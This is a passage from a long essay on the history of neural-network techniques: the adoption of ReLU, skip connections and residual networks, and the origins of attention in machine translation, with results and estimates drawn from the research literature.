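Three groups then adopted max(0, x) in quick succession. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, tested the components of convolutional networks on photographs of about 100 kinds of object. Their networks averaged the outputs of neighbouring units, so positive and negative outputs from an S-shaped curve could cancel. Making the outputs non-negative roughly doubled accuracy in some networks. The group mostly did this by taking absolute values, but also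 tried max(0, x), which they called the "positive part". The benefit came mainly from preventing cancellation and had little to do with fading gradients.

Vinod Nair and Hinton started from Boltzmann machines, whose units switch on with a probability given by the sigmoid. To let a unit express more than on or off, they replaced it with many copies that shared the same weights but had higher and higher thresholds. The expected number of copies switched on is a sum of sigmoids, which almost exactly equals the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$. At $x = 2$, both are about 2.1. Softplus is close to max(0, x), or ReLU, except near zero, so they used ReLU as a fast approximation.

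In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010), Nair and Hinton compared ReLU with binary units on NORB, a collection of images of toys against cluttered backgrounds. They pretrained some of the networks, which means that each layer first learned the patterns in its input without labels. With one hidden layer of 4,000 units and no pretraining, the error rate was 17.8% for ReLU and 23.0% for binary units. Pretraining reduced these to 16.5% and 18.7%. ReLU without pretraining therefore did better than binary units with it.

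The gradient passes through only one activation function in that network, so a product of ten small slopes cannot explain the gap. Nair and Hinton point to another advantage of ReLUs. If a photograph gets twice as bright, the outputs of ReLUs without offsets also double, so their relative sizes stay the same, while a binary unit can only be on or off.

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio ran the most direct test in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011). They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each on digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and distorted characters (NISTP), and a network with two larger hidden layers on NORB. The table gives the percentage of test images each version misclassified.

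| Activation function | Pretraining | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | 1.43 | 50.86 | 32.64 | 16.40 |
| Tanh | No | 1.57 | 52.62 | 36.46 | 19.29 |
| Softplus | No | 1.77 | 53.20 | 35.48 | 17.68 |
| ReLU | Yes | 1.20 | 49.96 | 32.86 | 16.46 |
| Tanh | Yes | 1.16 | 50.79 | 35.89 | 17.66 |

Without pretraining, ReLU networks made 3% to 15% fewer errors than tanh networks. These gains were useful, but too small to have forced anyone in 1990 to change their mind. More importantly, ReLU networks needed pretraining much less, and on the two larger datasets they did not need it at all.

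AlexNet's creators then found that a four-layer convolutional network reached a 25% error rate on its CIFAR-10 training images about six times as fast with ReLUs as with tanh. They had tuned the step size separately for each version, and they noted that the advantage varied with the network's design. Speech researchers soon found similar benefits. Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, cut the word error rate by 2 percentage points compared with sigmoids, on 300 hours of telephone conversations and without pretraining. In *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing*, very deep ReLU networks learned from random starting weights and made fewer errors than sigmoid networks of the same shape.

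The three groups that tried the function within three years did not discover it independently. Nair and Hinton cite the 2009 experiments, and Glorot and colleagues cite both. But the groups had different reasons for trying it. In an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics*, Bengio recalled that one of his students was working with neuroscientists, and that they tried rectifiers because real neurons seemed to behave that way. They found that they could "suddenly train very deep nets much more easily". The idea came from a contact with another field that could have happened years earlier or later.

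### Why nobody tried it sooner

The usual explanation for ReLU's delay is that its graph has a corner at zero, where the function has no slope, and backpropagation needs slopes. In their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville write that researchers of the early 2000s avoided ReLU out of a "somewhat superstitious" belief that activation functions must have a slope everywhere. In practice, a unit's summed input is almost never exactly zero, and when it is, a program can use either 0 or 1 as the slope. Nair and Hinton used 0 and addressed the issue in one sentence.

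The superstition was understandable, because smooth units had solved the problem that defeated the researchers of the 1960s. People seem to have concluded that smoothness was essential, but the method needs only a useful slope in most places. Theory encouraged this view for a while. As *Why Rectified Power Unit Networks Fail and How to Improve It* (2024) recounts, George Cybenko proved in 1989 that networks of sigmoid-like units can approximate any continuous function. Moshe Leshno and colleagues extended this in 1993 to every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, which includes ReLU. After 1993, then, there was no longer a theoretical reason to prefer sigmoids on the assumption that ReLU networks could represent less.

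Glorot and colleagues tested whether ReLU's corner hurts training by comparing it with softplus, a smooth version of the same function. If the corner were harmful, softplus should have done better, but without pretraining it did worse on all four datasets. On NORB they also made the softplus curve sharper in stages, and the error fell steadily from 17.68% for the ordinary curve to 16.40% for the full corner. Bengio had helped introduce softplus in a paper on option prices, so his group had known of a function similar to ReLU for about ten years before trying either one in deep image networks.

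The sigmoid also worked well enough. Goodfellow and his co-authors suggest it may have displaced ReLU in the 1980s because it does better in very small networks. Its output stays between 0 and 1 and can represent a probability, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge was a good reason to try it. With only two sigmoid layers, the sigmoids' slopes shrink the error signal to at most a sixteenth of its size, and a larger step size for the early layers can make up for that. Training such networks was slow, but people had no obvious fault to look for.

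From 2006, unsupervised pretraining gave the few researchers who wanted deep networks another way to train them. Hinton's version trained each layer in turn as a Boltzmann machine, then adjusted the whole network with backpropagation. Because this worked, researchers spent several years trying to explain why, and few asked whether a different activation function would make pretraining unnecessary. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues, written in 2011 but not published until 2016) notes that recent results had shown little benefit from pretraining once a network had suitable activation functions.

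The detour through pretraining was useful. Glorot and colleagues found that pretraining still helped a great deal when labels were scarce, as they usually were before ImageNet. It also led to ReLU. Nair and Hinton derived their units from the Boltzmann machines they used for pretraining, and Glorot and colleagues were looking for the sparse activity, with most units at zero, that had proved useful in pretrained networks.

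### Could a workstation of 1990 have shown the benefit?

Nobody could have run the experiments of 2010 and 2011 on the workstation that trained the 1989 digit reader. It performed about 250,000 useful operations per second. At that speed, the Montreal group's MNIST network would have taken 39 days to make one pass through its 50,000 training digits, and training takes many passes. Nair and Hinton's single-layer network would have taken about a year and a half to make one pass through NORB.

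A smaller experiment could have exposed the vanishing gradient. A network with ten hidden layers of 30 units each, trained on the 16-by-16 digits of 1989, has about 16,000 weights. A forward and backward pass on one digit takes 0.4 seconds, and printing the average gradient in each layer would have shown it shrinking almost to zero on its way back through the sigmoids. Replacing the sigmoid with max(0, x) and giving the starting weights a variance of $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each unit, would have kept the gradient at a reasonable size. Fifty passes through the 7,291 training digits take 39 hours, so a researcher could have trained both versions in less than four days. The ReLU network would probably have learned to recognize digits, while the sigmoid network would have stayed close to guessing.

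Nobody needed ten layers to read digits. A sigmoid network with one or two hidden layers would have done about as well as the deep ReLU network, so a sceptic could have said that the experiment solved a problem the researcher had created. When Karpathy added modern techniques to the 1989 digit reader, ReLU made no substantial difference by itself. A researcher in 1990 could therefore have demonstrated the mechanism easily, but would have struggled to show that ReLU helped with a problem people cared about.

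Speed is the best reason to think that people nevertheless missed something valuable. A group whose training runs took three days would have welcomed finishing in half a day, but it is unclear whether ReLU would have made that possible. The AlexNet paper measured the sixfold gain on a harder task, and Karpathy compared final errors, not how quickly each version reached them. If ReLU even doubled training speed for small convolutional networks, the field could have run twice as many experiments for 20 years by changing one line of code.

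By the tests set out earlier, ReLU is the closest case so far to a hard search. The formula was in print, neuroscientists were using it, and Hochreiter had identified the problem it helps with by 1991, nearly two decades before the solution caught on. But the missing discovery was that a known formula was useful, and very few people were looking for it because most had stopped trying to train deep networks.

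### Other ways to train a deep network

In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, at Google, introduced batch normalization, which made it possible to train a deep network without ReLU. For each unit, the program subtracts the average of the unit's sums over a small batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a scale and an offset that the network learns. This keeps most sums near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. They tested it on a deep ImageNet network with sigmoids in place of ReLUs. Without normalization, the network never did better than guessing among the 1,000 categories. With it, accuracy reached 69.8%, compared with 72.2% for the original ReLU network.

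Jeffrey Pennington, Samuel Schoenholz and Surya Ganguli showed in 2017 that very deep tanh networks also learn quickly if each layer's starting weights form an orthogonal matrix, which rotates a signal without stretching or shrinking it in any direction. The $1/n$ rule preserves a signal's size only on average, so the signal can still shrink in some directions and grow in others. Orthogonal weights avoid this if the sums stay small enough for tanh to be nearly a straight line. Pennington and his colleagues found that these tanh networks could learn faster than deep ReLU networks.

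Cireşan's digit networks had already worked with long training and random starting weights of a suitable size. Those weights had a variance of 0.00083, close to the 0.001 that the $1/n$ rule gives for a layer with 1,000 inputs.

Every step in Carter's hard-steps model is necessary. Progress required some way of getting a usable error signal through many layers, but ReLU was only one of the ways. When any one of several discoveries would be enough, their rates add. Suppose there are five, each with an expected wait of 50 years. The expected wait for the first of them to arrive is 10 years, and the chance of waiting more than 20 years is $e^{-2}$, or 14%, compared with 67% if there were only one. If the field had needed all five in order, it would have waited 250 years on average.

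With so many routes to a solution, bad luck is a less likely explanation for the long delay. Researchers put three of these remedies to use between 2006 and 2015: pretraining, ReLU and batch normalization. If remedies had arrived at that rate of 0.3 a year since 1986, the chance of seeing none in the 20 years before 2006 would be $e^{-6}$, or about one in 400. Starting the count in the year of the first success exaggerates the rate, but even at half the rate the chance is only 5%. The rate had almost certainly gone up. More people were trying to train deep networks, and their computers were powerful enough to make success worthwhile. The remedies had not become easier to think of, since each is a few lines of arithmetic.

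## Why did skip connections become standard only in 2015?

By 2014, ReLU and well-chosen starting weights had made networks of about 20 layers practical. Results on ImageNet had improved as networks got deeper, so adding more layers was the obvious next step, but beyond about 20 the results got worse. The standard fix became adding a layer's input to its output. This takes little more than one addition in code, and Frank Rosenblatt had described networks with connections that skip layers in the early 1960s.

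### Adding the input back

An ordinary layer turns its input $x$ into $F(x)$. With a skip connection, it produces

$$y = x + F(x)$$

If $x$ passes unchanged, as it does here, researchers call the path a residual connection, because $F$ only has to supply the residual, which is the difference between the input and the desired output. The path adds no weights and almost no computation.

In the backward pass, an ordinary layer multiplies the gradient by its slope $F'$, and a residual layer multiplies it by $1 + F'$. If a network has ten layers of one unit each and $F' = 0.1$ in every layer, the gradient shrinks to $0.1^{10}$, or one ten-billionth, of its size without skip connections, but grows to $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times its size with them. If the slopes are all $-0.1$ instead, the gradient with skip connections shrinks to $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ times its size, which is still large enough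 to learn from.

At each layer, the gradient can pass through $F$ or go around it, so there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, routes back through the network. The route around every layer contributes 1 to the total of 2.6. The ten routes through a single layer contribute 0.1 each, and the 45 routes through two layers contribute 0.01 each. Routes through more than three layers together contribute less than 1% of the total. *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (Zhang, Botev and Martens, 2022) cites evidence that real residual networks also behave like a collection of shallower networks during training.

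### Deeper networks that did worse

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2015) compared plain networks, which have no skip connections, with networks that have them. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images for which each network's first guess was wrong.

| Layers | Plain network | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
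| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

The 34-layer plain network did worse than the 18-layer one even on the images it had trained on, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap. If its 16 extra layers had copied their input, it would have matched the shallower network. A solution at least that good therefore existed, but gradient descent didn't find it, even with three times as much training.

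Despite what the ten-layer calculation suggests, He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be why their plain networks trained poorly. Those networks used batch normalization, and the team checked that the gradients stayed a healthy size. They suspected instead that a stack of layers has trouble learning to copy its input. With a skip connection, the layers can copy the input by pushing their weights towards zero. In the trained networks, the layers inside the skip connections tended to produce small outputs, which fits this explanation. But the team left the cause of the plain networks' difficulty for later study. They had arrived at the design by trying various ways to train deeper networks, and they could show that it worked before anyone fully understood why.

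With skip connections, accuracy kept improving up to 152 layers. A single 152-layer network left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 4.49% of validation images. Six networks combined did so for 3.57% of test images and won the 2015 ImageNet contest. The leading entries of the year before were VGG, with 19 layers and an error rate of 7.3%, and GoogLeNet, with 22 layers and 6.7%, according to a chart in the conference slides of He, Zhang and colleagues (2016).

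Faster computers do not explain this jump. The 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiplications per image, fewer than VGG's 19.6 billion. The team also found that a 56-layer plain network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and that skip connections fixed this. Based on the layer sizes, training a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of what AlexNet took. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 could have done it in a few hours.

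### Why the plus sign was not quite enough

Adding the input back can create a new problem by making the signal grow too large. The usual starting weights make the output of $F$ about as large as its input, so each addition doubles the signal's average square. After 50 additions, the average square is $2^{50}$, or about a million billion, times its original value. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) showed in *Fixup Initialization* that the gradients then explode too. They could not train a 110-layer residual network from standard starting weights without normalization, even at a tenth of the usual step size, although another group managed it with longer training.

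Batch normalization prevents the explosion by keeping the output of $F$ at a fixed size. Each addition then contributes about the same amount, so 50 additions multiply the average square by roughly 50. The technique was new in early 2015, and the Microsoft team used it in every network that December.

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma later found that smaller starting weights also work. In a network with $L$ skip connections that each span two layers, dividing the starting weights of those layers by $\sqrt{L}$ is enough. With this rule and a few refinements, they trained residual networks of up to 10,000 layers without normalization.

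A researcher who tried $x + F(x)$ with ReLUs in 2012 might therefore have seen the signal explode and concluded that skip connections were useless. The second ingredient also took only one line of code, but the researcher would have had to guess both. Someone using tanh in the 1990s would have had less trouble, because tanh never exceeds 1, so the sum grows slowly.

### How close did earlier researchers come?

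Rosenblatt's design had three layers, and he called its skip connections a form of cross-coupling. He had no general method for training hidden layers, so he could not have seen that these connections help gradients propagate.

By the 1990s, researchers fairly often connected a network's input directly to its output as well as through the hidden layer. The hidden units then had to learn only what a weighted sum of the inputs missed. Yoshua Bengio's early neural language model, published in 2003, had "direct connections" of this kind. These connections helped a little, but a network with one hidden layer has no long chain of derivatives for them to bypass.

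Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock came closer in 1988. They connected every layer to all the later ones, so the error could reach the first layer in a single jump. But each connection had its own weights, which started at random and had to be learned. This design needs 55 tables of weights instead of ten for a network with ten layers, and 5,050 instead of 100 for one with 100 layers. Passing the input along unchanged adds no tables, and that simplification made very deep networks practical.

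Sepp Hochreiter had already described copying a value forward unchanged in his 1991 thesis. He was studying recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their own state back in at every step. Backpropagation treats a sequence of 100 steps like a network of 100 layers, so the gradient fades in the same way. Hochreiter analysed this problem and proposed to fix it by letting a unit pass its value to itself with a weight of exactly 1.

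Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber built the cure into the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which they published in 1997. An LSTM stores information in memory cells. At each step, the network adds something to a cell's old value $c_{t-1}$:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + F$$

The LSTM update is the residual formula with time steps in place of layers. Gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1, control how much the network adds. A 1999 version has another gate that lets the network forget the old value. LSTMs led in language tasks until the transformer, introduced in 2017, overtook them.

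### From time steps to layers

In May 2015, seven months before the Microsoft paper, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, carried the LSTM's gates over to ordinary deep networks. Each layer of a highway network computes

$$y = T(x)\,H(x) + (1 - T(x))\,x$$

where $H$ is an ordinary layer and $T$ is a gate. When $T$ is 0, the layer copies its input, and when $T$ is 1, it behaves like a plain layer. Training starts with the gates nearly closed, another trick from the LSTM. With a starting offset of −2, for instance, $T$ is about 0.12 and each layer passes on 88% of its input.

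*Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, July 2015) compared plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on handwritten digits. The two kinds had about the same number of weights, and the team tried 100 random combinations of training settings for each. Plain networks did very well at 10 and 20 layers but much worse at greater depths. At 100 layers, the highway network's training error was less than one-hundredth of the plain network's.

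The highway papers showed that very deep networks could learn, but gave little evidence that the extra depth improved accuracy. On MNIST digits, highway networks with 50 and 100 layers did about as well as those with 10 and 20. On CIFAR-10, a 19-layer network classified 92.5% of images correctly, while a thinner 32-layer one classified 91.2%. The Microsoft team reached 93.6% with 110 layers, then showed a large benefit from depth on ImageNet. Their paper describes highway networks as concurrent work and points out that these had not gained accuracy from extreme depth.

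The two designs are closely related. In the general form of the highway formula, $H(x)$ and $x$ have separate gates, and setting both to 1 gives $x + H(x)$. The version that Srivastava and his colleagues trained requires the gates to add up to 1, which rules out that setting. The Microsoft team dropped the gates.

Schmidhuber has since argued that his group developed residual connections first. *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) notes that a paper on residual connections is the most cited scientific article of the century and gives a timeline of the idea. In June 2026 he published another essay, which traces residual connections and several other parts of modern AI to work in Munich in 1991.

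In *Five Months in Munich*, a reply to the later essay, Maier (2026) accepts that the idea passed from Hochreiter's thesis through the LSTM and highway networks to the Microsoft paper, and thinks people should cite it that way. But Maier objects that an idea in a 1991 report is not a system that works at today's scale. Computing was vastly more expensive then, and the idea needed several generations of hardware and much experimental work to become robust.

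The cost of computing explains less about skip connections than about the development of AI in general, because the LSTM, which used the same idea, already worked on the computers of the 1990s. Expensive computing delayed the very deep image networks that later needed skip connections, but by then people had been using the idea on sequences for years.

### Half a century or fifteen months?

Skip connections became standard just over 50 years after Rosenblatt's networks and 24 years after Hochreiter's thesis. But the first practical networks of about 20 layers, VGG and GoogLeNet, appeared only in September 2014. Highway networks followed eight months later, and the Microsoft paper 15 months after VGG and GoogLeNet.

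The delay before a design-hard step should be counted from when people started looking for a solution. For most of the 50 years, nobody had a network deep enough to need skip connections. In the 18-layer results, the error rates with and without them differ by only 0.06 percentage points, so there was little to gain at moderate depth. Skip connections did make the 18-layer network learn faster at first, but a group could easily have done without them.

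One objection is that those 18-layer networks already had ReLUs, good starting weights and batch normalization, while a ten-layer sigmoid network of 1995 had none of these. Skip connections, like these other remedies, would have helped the older network, so the problem of training such networks did go without this solution for more than 20 years. But very few people were trying to train them in those years.

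Demonstrating skip connections would have taken little computing time by the end of the 1990s. One pass through 60,000 digits with the 50-layer networks of the highway experiment takes about 90 billion operations. The workstation that trained LeCun's 1989 digit reader would have needed four days for it. A machine 100 times as fast, which is a cautious estimate for 1999, would have needed an hour. But the resulting 50-layer network would have read digits only about as well as a ten-layer one, which probably would not have persuaded many people.

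The delay was short for the problem that appeared in 2014. If the average wait for a solution had been 20 years at that year's rate of searching, the chance of finding one within 15 months would have been about 6%. Researchers also found more than one solution. Besides highway networks and the Microsoft design, Srivastava and colleagues mention a similar model, also inspired by the LSTM, that another group had proposed by July 2015. These discoveries were not independent, since they drew on the same LSTM and the Microsoft paper cites the highway papers, but they suggest that the idea was easy to find once people wanted deeper networks.

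Researchers may have done as much searching in 15 months of 2014 and 2015 as a smaller field would do in decades, so the length of the delay may understate the effort. But three people at a Swiss laboratory developed highway networks using graphics cards donated by Nvidia, so I would not infer from this case that the idea needed an enormous search. The relevant delay is much closer to 15 months than to 50 years.

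### Very deep networks without skip connections

Other methods can now train very deep plain networks, but they came later and work less well. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks of 10,000 layers just by choosing the starting weights carefully, in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018). They combined tanh units with orthogonal weights, as Pennington's group had in 2017, and started all the weights at zero except those at the centre of each sliding window. A 4,000-layer network with orthogonal weights reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits after about seven passes through the data, while one with ordinary random weights of the same average size was still below 60% after 60 passes.

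The 10,000-layer network classified 82% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy suffered partly because the network shrank the images early to save computation, and a 50-layer network that didn't do this reached 89.9%. That matched the best result Xiao and colleagues could find for tanh networks but fell short of the residual networks of 2015. They concluded that skip connections probably do more than make training easier. Extra depth also stopped helping after tens or hundreds of layers, as it did for the Microsoft team, whose 1,202-layer network made more errors on new images than its 110-layer one.

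ReLU networks have another problem that the rule for starting weights does not fix. A variance of $2/n$ keeps signals the right size, but every layer makes the signals from different inputs more alike. Zhang, Botev and Martens use a formula for wide networks in which the similarity between two inputs rises from 0 to about 0.87 after ten layers and 0.98 after 34, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The network then can't easily distinguish one image from another. They reduce this problem by giving ReLU a slope for negative inputs too. With a negative slope of 0.5, for example, the signals converge only a fifth as fast at each layer. By choosing the slope to suit the depth, they trained a 50-layer plain network that nearly matched its residual counterpart on ImageNet, which they say nobody had done before.

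These methods often also need a more complex optimizer. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) describes plain networks that learn about as fast as residual ones, but only when trained with K-FAC, an optimizer that accounts for how the weights jointly affect the error.

Transformers are even harder to train without skip connections. Their attention layers replace each position in a text with a weighted average of several positions, and repeated averaging makes the positions alike. Suppose two positions hold the values 0 and 1, and each layer replaces each value with three quarters of itself plus one quarter of the other. The difference between them halves at every layer and falls to about a thousandth after ten. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (He, Martens and colleagues, 2023) redesigned the attention layers to prevent this.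 The resulting transformers matched standard ones without using skip connections, but needed about five times as many training steps.

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, have since trained 24-layer transformers without skip connections, with a small drop in performance. They combined orthogonal starting weights, an optimizer of the same general kind as K-FAC and adjustments to attention. These networks also lost much less accuracy than networks with skip connections when the team rounded their internal numbers to save memory, because skip connections tend to let a few extreme values build up.

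Skip connections were not strictly necessary, but the known substitutes were much harder to find. Each relies on theory that hardly existed in 2015. The first 10,000-layer plain network came in 2018, and one that could nearly compete on ImageNet came in 2022. The substitutes were probably easier to find than these dates suggest, since few people look for a second solution to a problem that a simple addition already solves.

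### Does the LSTM count for or against a hard search?

In his thesis as a diploma student, Hochreiter both diagnosed the vanishing gradient and proposed copying the signal unchanged. This is strong evidence that the idea itself didn't take a long search to find. Once someone understood why the signal faded, a path that multiplied it by exactly 1 was a natural thing to try.

The 18 years between the LSTM and highway networks, however, suggest that the design step was hard. A recurrent network unrolled over its time steps looks like a deep network, and Schmidhuber worked on both. He co-authored the 2010 study in which Cireşan's plain digit-recognition networks set a record. One of them had nine hidden layers, but it lacked the skip path that Schmidhuber's LSTM had been using for 13 years. If the people who knew the idea best did not think of applying it to deep networks, that step cannot have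 been obvious.

But they had little reason to look for it. Their record-setting digit network had fewer hidden layers, so they didn't need to solve the problem of adding depth. When Schmidhuber's group turned to networks of 50 layers and more, they started from a block that closely resembled an LSTM and then simplified it. On balance, the LSTM is evidence against the view that the search was hard. It shows that researchers can use a good solution in one part of their field for many years without applying it elsewhere, then adopt it within months when another part runs into the same problem.

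## Did attention arrive late?

Skip connections carry information up through a network's layers, and attention carries it from one part of a text to another. Together with simple feedforward layers, they make up the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers first used attention in a neural translation system in 2014, but some trace the idea to work from 1991 or even 1964. The delay was therefore anywhere from almost nothing to 50 years, depending on what counts as the same idea.

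### A weighted average

Attention works on a set of stored vectors, such as one for each word of a sentence, and a query, which is a vector describing the information to look for at the current step. The network first scores how well each stored vector matches the query. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the corresponding entries of two vectors and adds the results. If the stored vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and the query is (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and 3.

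A function called softmax then turns the scores $s_i$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

In the example, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 20.09, so the weights are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. Finally, the network averages the stored vectors using these weights and gets (0.91, 0.76), which is closest to the third vector.

Every step has a useful slope, so backpropagation can train the parts of the network that produce the query and the stored vectors. If the network picked only the best match, gradient descent would fail as it did with the on-off units of the 1960s. Many designs store two vectors for each word, a key for computing the score and a value for the average, but this example uses one vector for both.

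### A sentence in a thousand numbers

The neural translation systems of 2013 and 2014 used two recurrent networks. An encoder read the English sentence one word at a time and condensed it into a single vector, and a decoder generated the French translation from that vector. In one Montreal system the vector had 1,000 entries, whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

Kyunghyun Cho joined Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal in August 2013. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* (2026), he recalled that Bengio suggested machine translation, although Cho had no training in it and thought nobody else in the laboratory had either. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014), by Cho, Bahdanau and others in the group, found that the group's design translated long sentences poorly. The group also tried cutting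 long sentences into short clauses and translating these separately, and *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports that this improved the results.

Google had a similar system and more hardware. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM with 384 million weights for about ten days on eight GPUs. They found that reversing the order of the English words helped a lot, probably because it put the first English words next to the first French ones. Cho's group used one GPU. He recalled thinking that companies could supply more data and computing, so a university group should look for a better algorithm.

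Dzmitry Bahdanau, a master's student, was an intern in the group. He gave his account in an email that Andrej Karpathy made public in 2024. He had doubted from the start that a sentence should be squeezed into one vector, and imagined two cursors instead, one moving through the source sentence and the other through the translation. With five weeks left, he didn't have time to program a method that worked out every possible path of the cursors. He tried moving both forward in step, which worked to some extent but seemed inelegant. Then he thought of letting the decoder learn where to look, as his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts in school translation exercises. He wrote this as a softmax and a weighted average, and it worked the first time.

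Cho remembers Bahdanau explaining the idea on paper one morning. Halfway through, Cho could tell it would work, and three or four days later they had results that confirmed it.

### What it did for long sentences

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word. Before writing each French word, the decoder scored all the vectors with a small neural network and used the scores to take a weighted average. An average is more useful than a single vector because the translation of one word can depend on another. To translate "the" in "the man", the decoder has to know that the next word will be *homme*, which calls for *l'* rather than *le* or *la*.

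The attention system scored higher than the old one on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. When both systems were trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. When the limit was 30 words, attention raised it from 13.9 to 21.5, so the attention system trained on the shorter sentences still beat the old system trained on sentences of up to 50 words. The old system's quality fell sharply as sentences got longer, but the attention system trained with the 50-word limit showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more.

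With longer training, the attention system scored 28.5. Moses, a conventional system that looks up phrases, scored 33.3, although the attention system scored slightly higher on sentences without rare words. Google's LSTM scored 30.6 on its own and 34.8 when five copies were combined. The systems had different vocabularies and sizes, so the scores don't isolate the effect of attention, but they do show that in September 2014 a large machine and a simple trick could still make up for the lack of attention.

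### Three papers in two months

In October 2014, six or seven weeks after Bahdanau's paper, two other groups published similar mechanisms. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave a network an external memory, hoping it would learn simple programs for tasks like copying and sorting. The network reads the memory by comparing a key with every stored vector, applying a softmax to the similarity scores and taking the weighted average of the vectors. Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook described Memory Networks, which search stored sentences to answer questions.

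If the average wait for attention had been 20 years, the chance of a second, independent discovery within six weeks would have been about 0.6%. With an average wait of six months, it would have been 21%, or 36 times as high. Even if cheaper experiments had been multiplying the total number of trials by 2.5 each year, the chance would have been about 10%. At first sight, the timing strongly suggests that the idea had recently become easy.

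The Memory Networks of 2014 picked the single best match from memory. According to *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015), this made them hard to train by backpropagation, and people had to tell the network during training which sentences were relevant. About five months after the original, Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the choice with a softmax. Their network needed only questions and answers for training, but it made more errors on a set of small reasoning tasks, 12.6% compared with 6.7% for the original trained with the relevant sentences marked.

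Neural Turing Machines used the same operation, but its first author, Alex Graves, had already published a similar one. His *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (August 2013) described a network that produces handwriting from typed text. Each letter takes many pen movements, so the network has to track which letter it is on. Graves gave it a "soft window", a weighted average of the letters around a position that the network controls. This window only moves forward, which suits handwriting but not translation, where the decoder has to jump around the source sentence because languages order their words differently.

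Bahdanau and colleagues cite the handwriting paper as a similar approach, and Bahdanau said in the email that he might have read it before he had his idea. Sutskever and colleagues call Bahdanau's mechanism an elegant variant of Graves's. Graves and colleagues list both the handwriting paper and Bahdanau's among their precursors. Six weeks is very little time to build and test a Neural Turing Machine, so I doubt Graves and colleagues took the idea from Montreal. They didn't need to, because Graves could have extended his own mechanism.

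The 0.6% applies only to independent searches, and these two shared a starting point. Once the soft window was published, the remaining step was to let the network choose a position by its content. Two groups took that step within a year, which is good evidence that it was easy for people who knew the handwriting paper. The coincidence doesn't show how hard it was to think of the soft window.

### Was it waiting for GPUs?

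Bahdanau thinks attention would soon have appeared without him or Graves. In his email he called it "a nearly obvious idea" and said it hadn't appeared earlier because GPUs weren't yet fast enough to make people take deep learning seriously.

The training time in his own experiment supports this. His best model trained for 252 hours on one graphics card. If an ordinary processor were 40 times slower, as Cireşan and colleagues found in 2010, the same run would have taken about 14 months on one. Data was less of an obstacle, because much of the training text came from parliaments and the United Nations, which had been translating their proceedings for decades.

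The short time between the problem and its solution is better evidence. Bahdanau and colleagues cite a 1997 proposal for a neural network that translates directly, but little seems to have come of it. The systems that made long sentences a pressing difficulty date from 2013, so researchers worked on the problem for about a year before attention solved it.

Inventors are not ideal judges of how obvious their ideas were, because it is difficult to remember not having an idea after seeing it work. Bahdanau had tried other designs first, and Cho, who had been working on the same problem for longer, came to the office that morning with an idea of his own that he later called primitive. Cho's instant recognition shows that attention was easy to appreciate, but not that it was easy to think of. He also said that a lot of luck went into the paper. Still, the search took a few groups one year, which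 is short even if they were lucky.

### Kernel averaging in 1964

The strongest argument for a long delay is that versions of the mathematics behind attention are older. Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each proposed in 1964 to predict an unknown quantity by averaging known examples, with more weight on those most like the new case. To estimate a house's price, one would average the prices of other houses, giving more weight to the most similar ones. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) uses this method to explain the basic idea of attention.

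The resemblance is close. A common choice is to make the weight of an example $k$ proportional to $e^{-|q-k|^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $q$ is the new case and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The squared distance is $|q|^2 + |k|^2 - 2\,q\cdot k$. If all the examples have the same length $|k|$, the first two terms contribute the same factor to every weight, which cancels when we divide by the total. Each weight is then proportional to $e^{q\cdot k/\sigma^2}$, so the weights are a softmax of scaled dot products.

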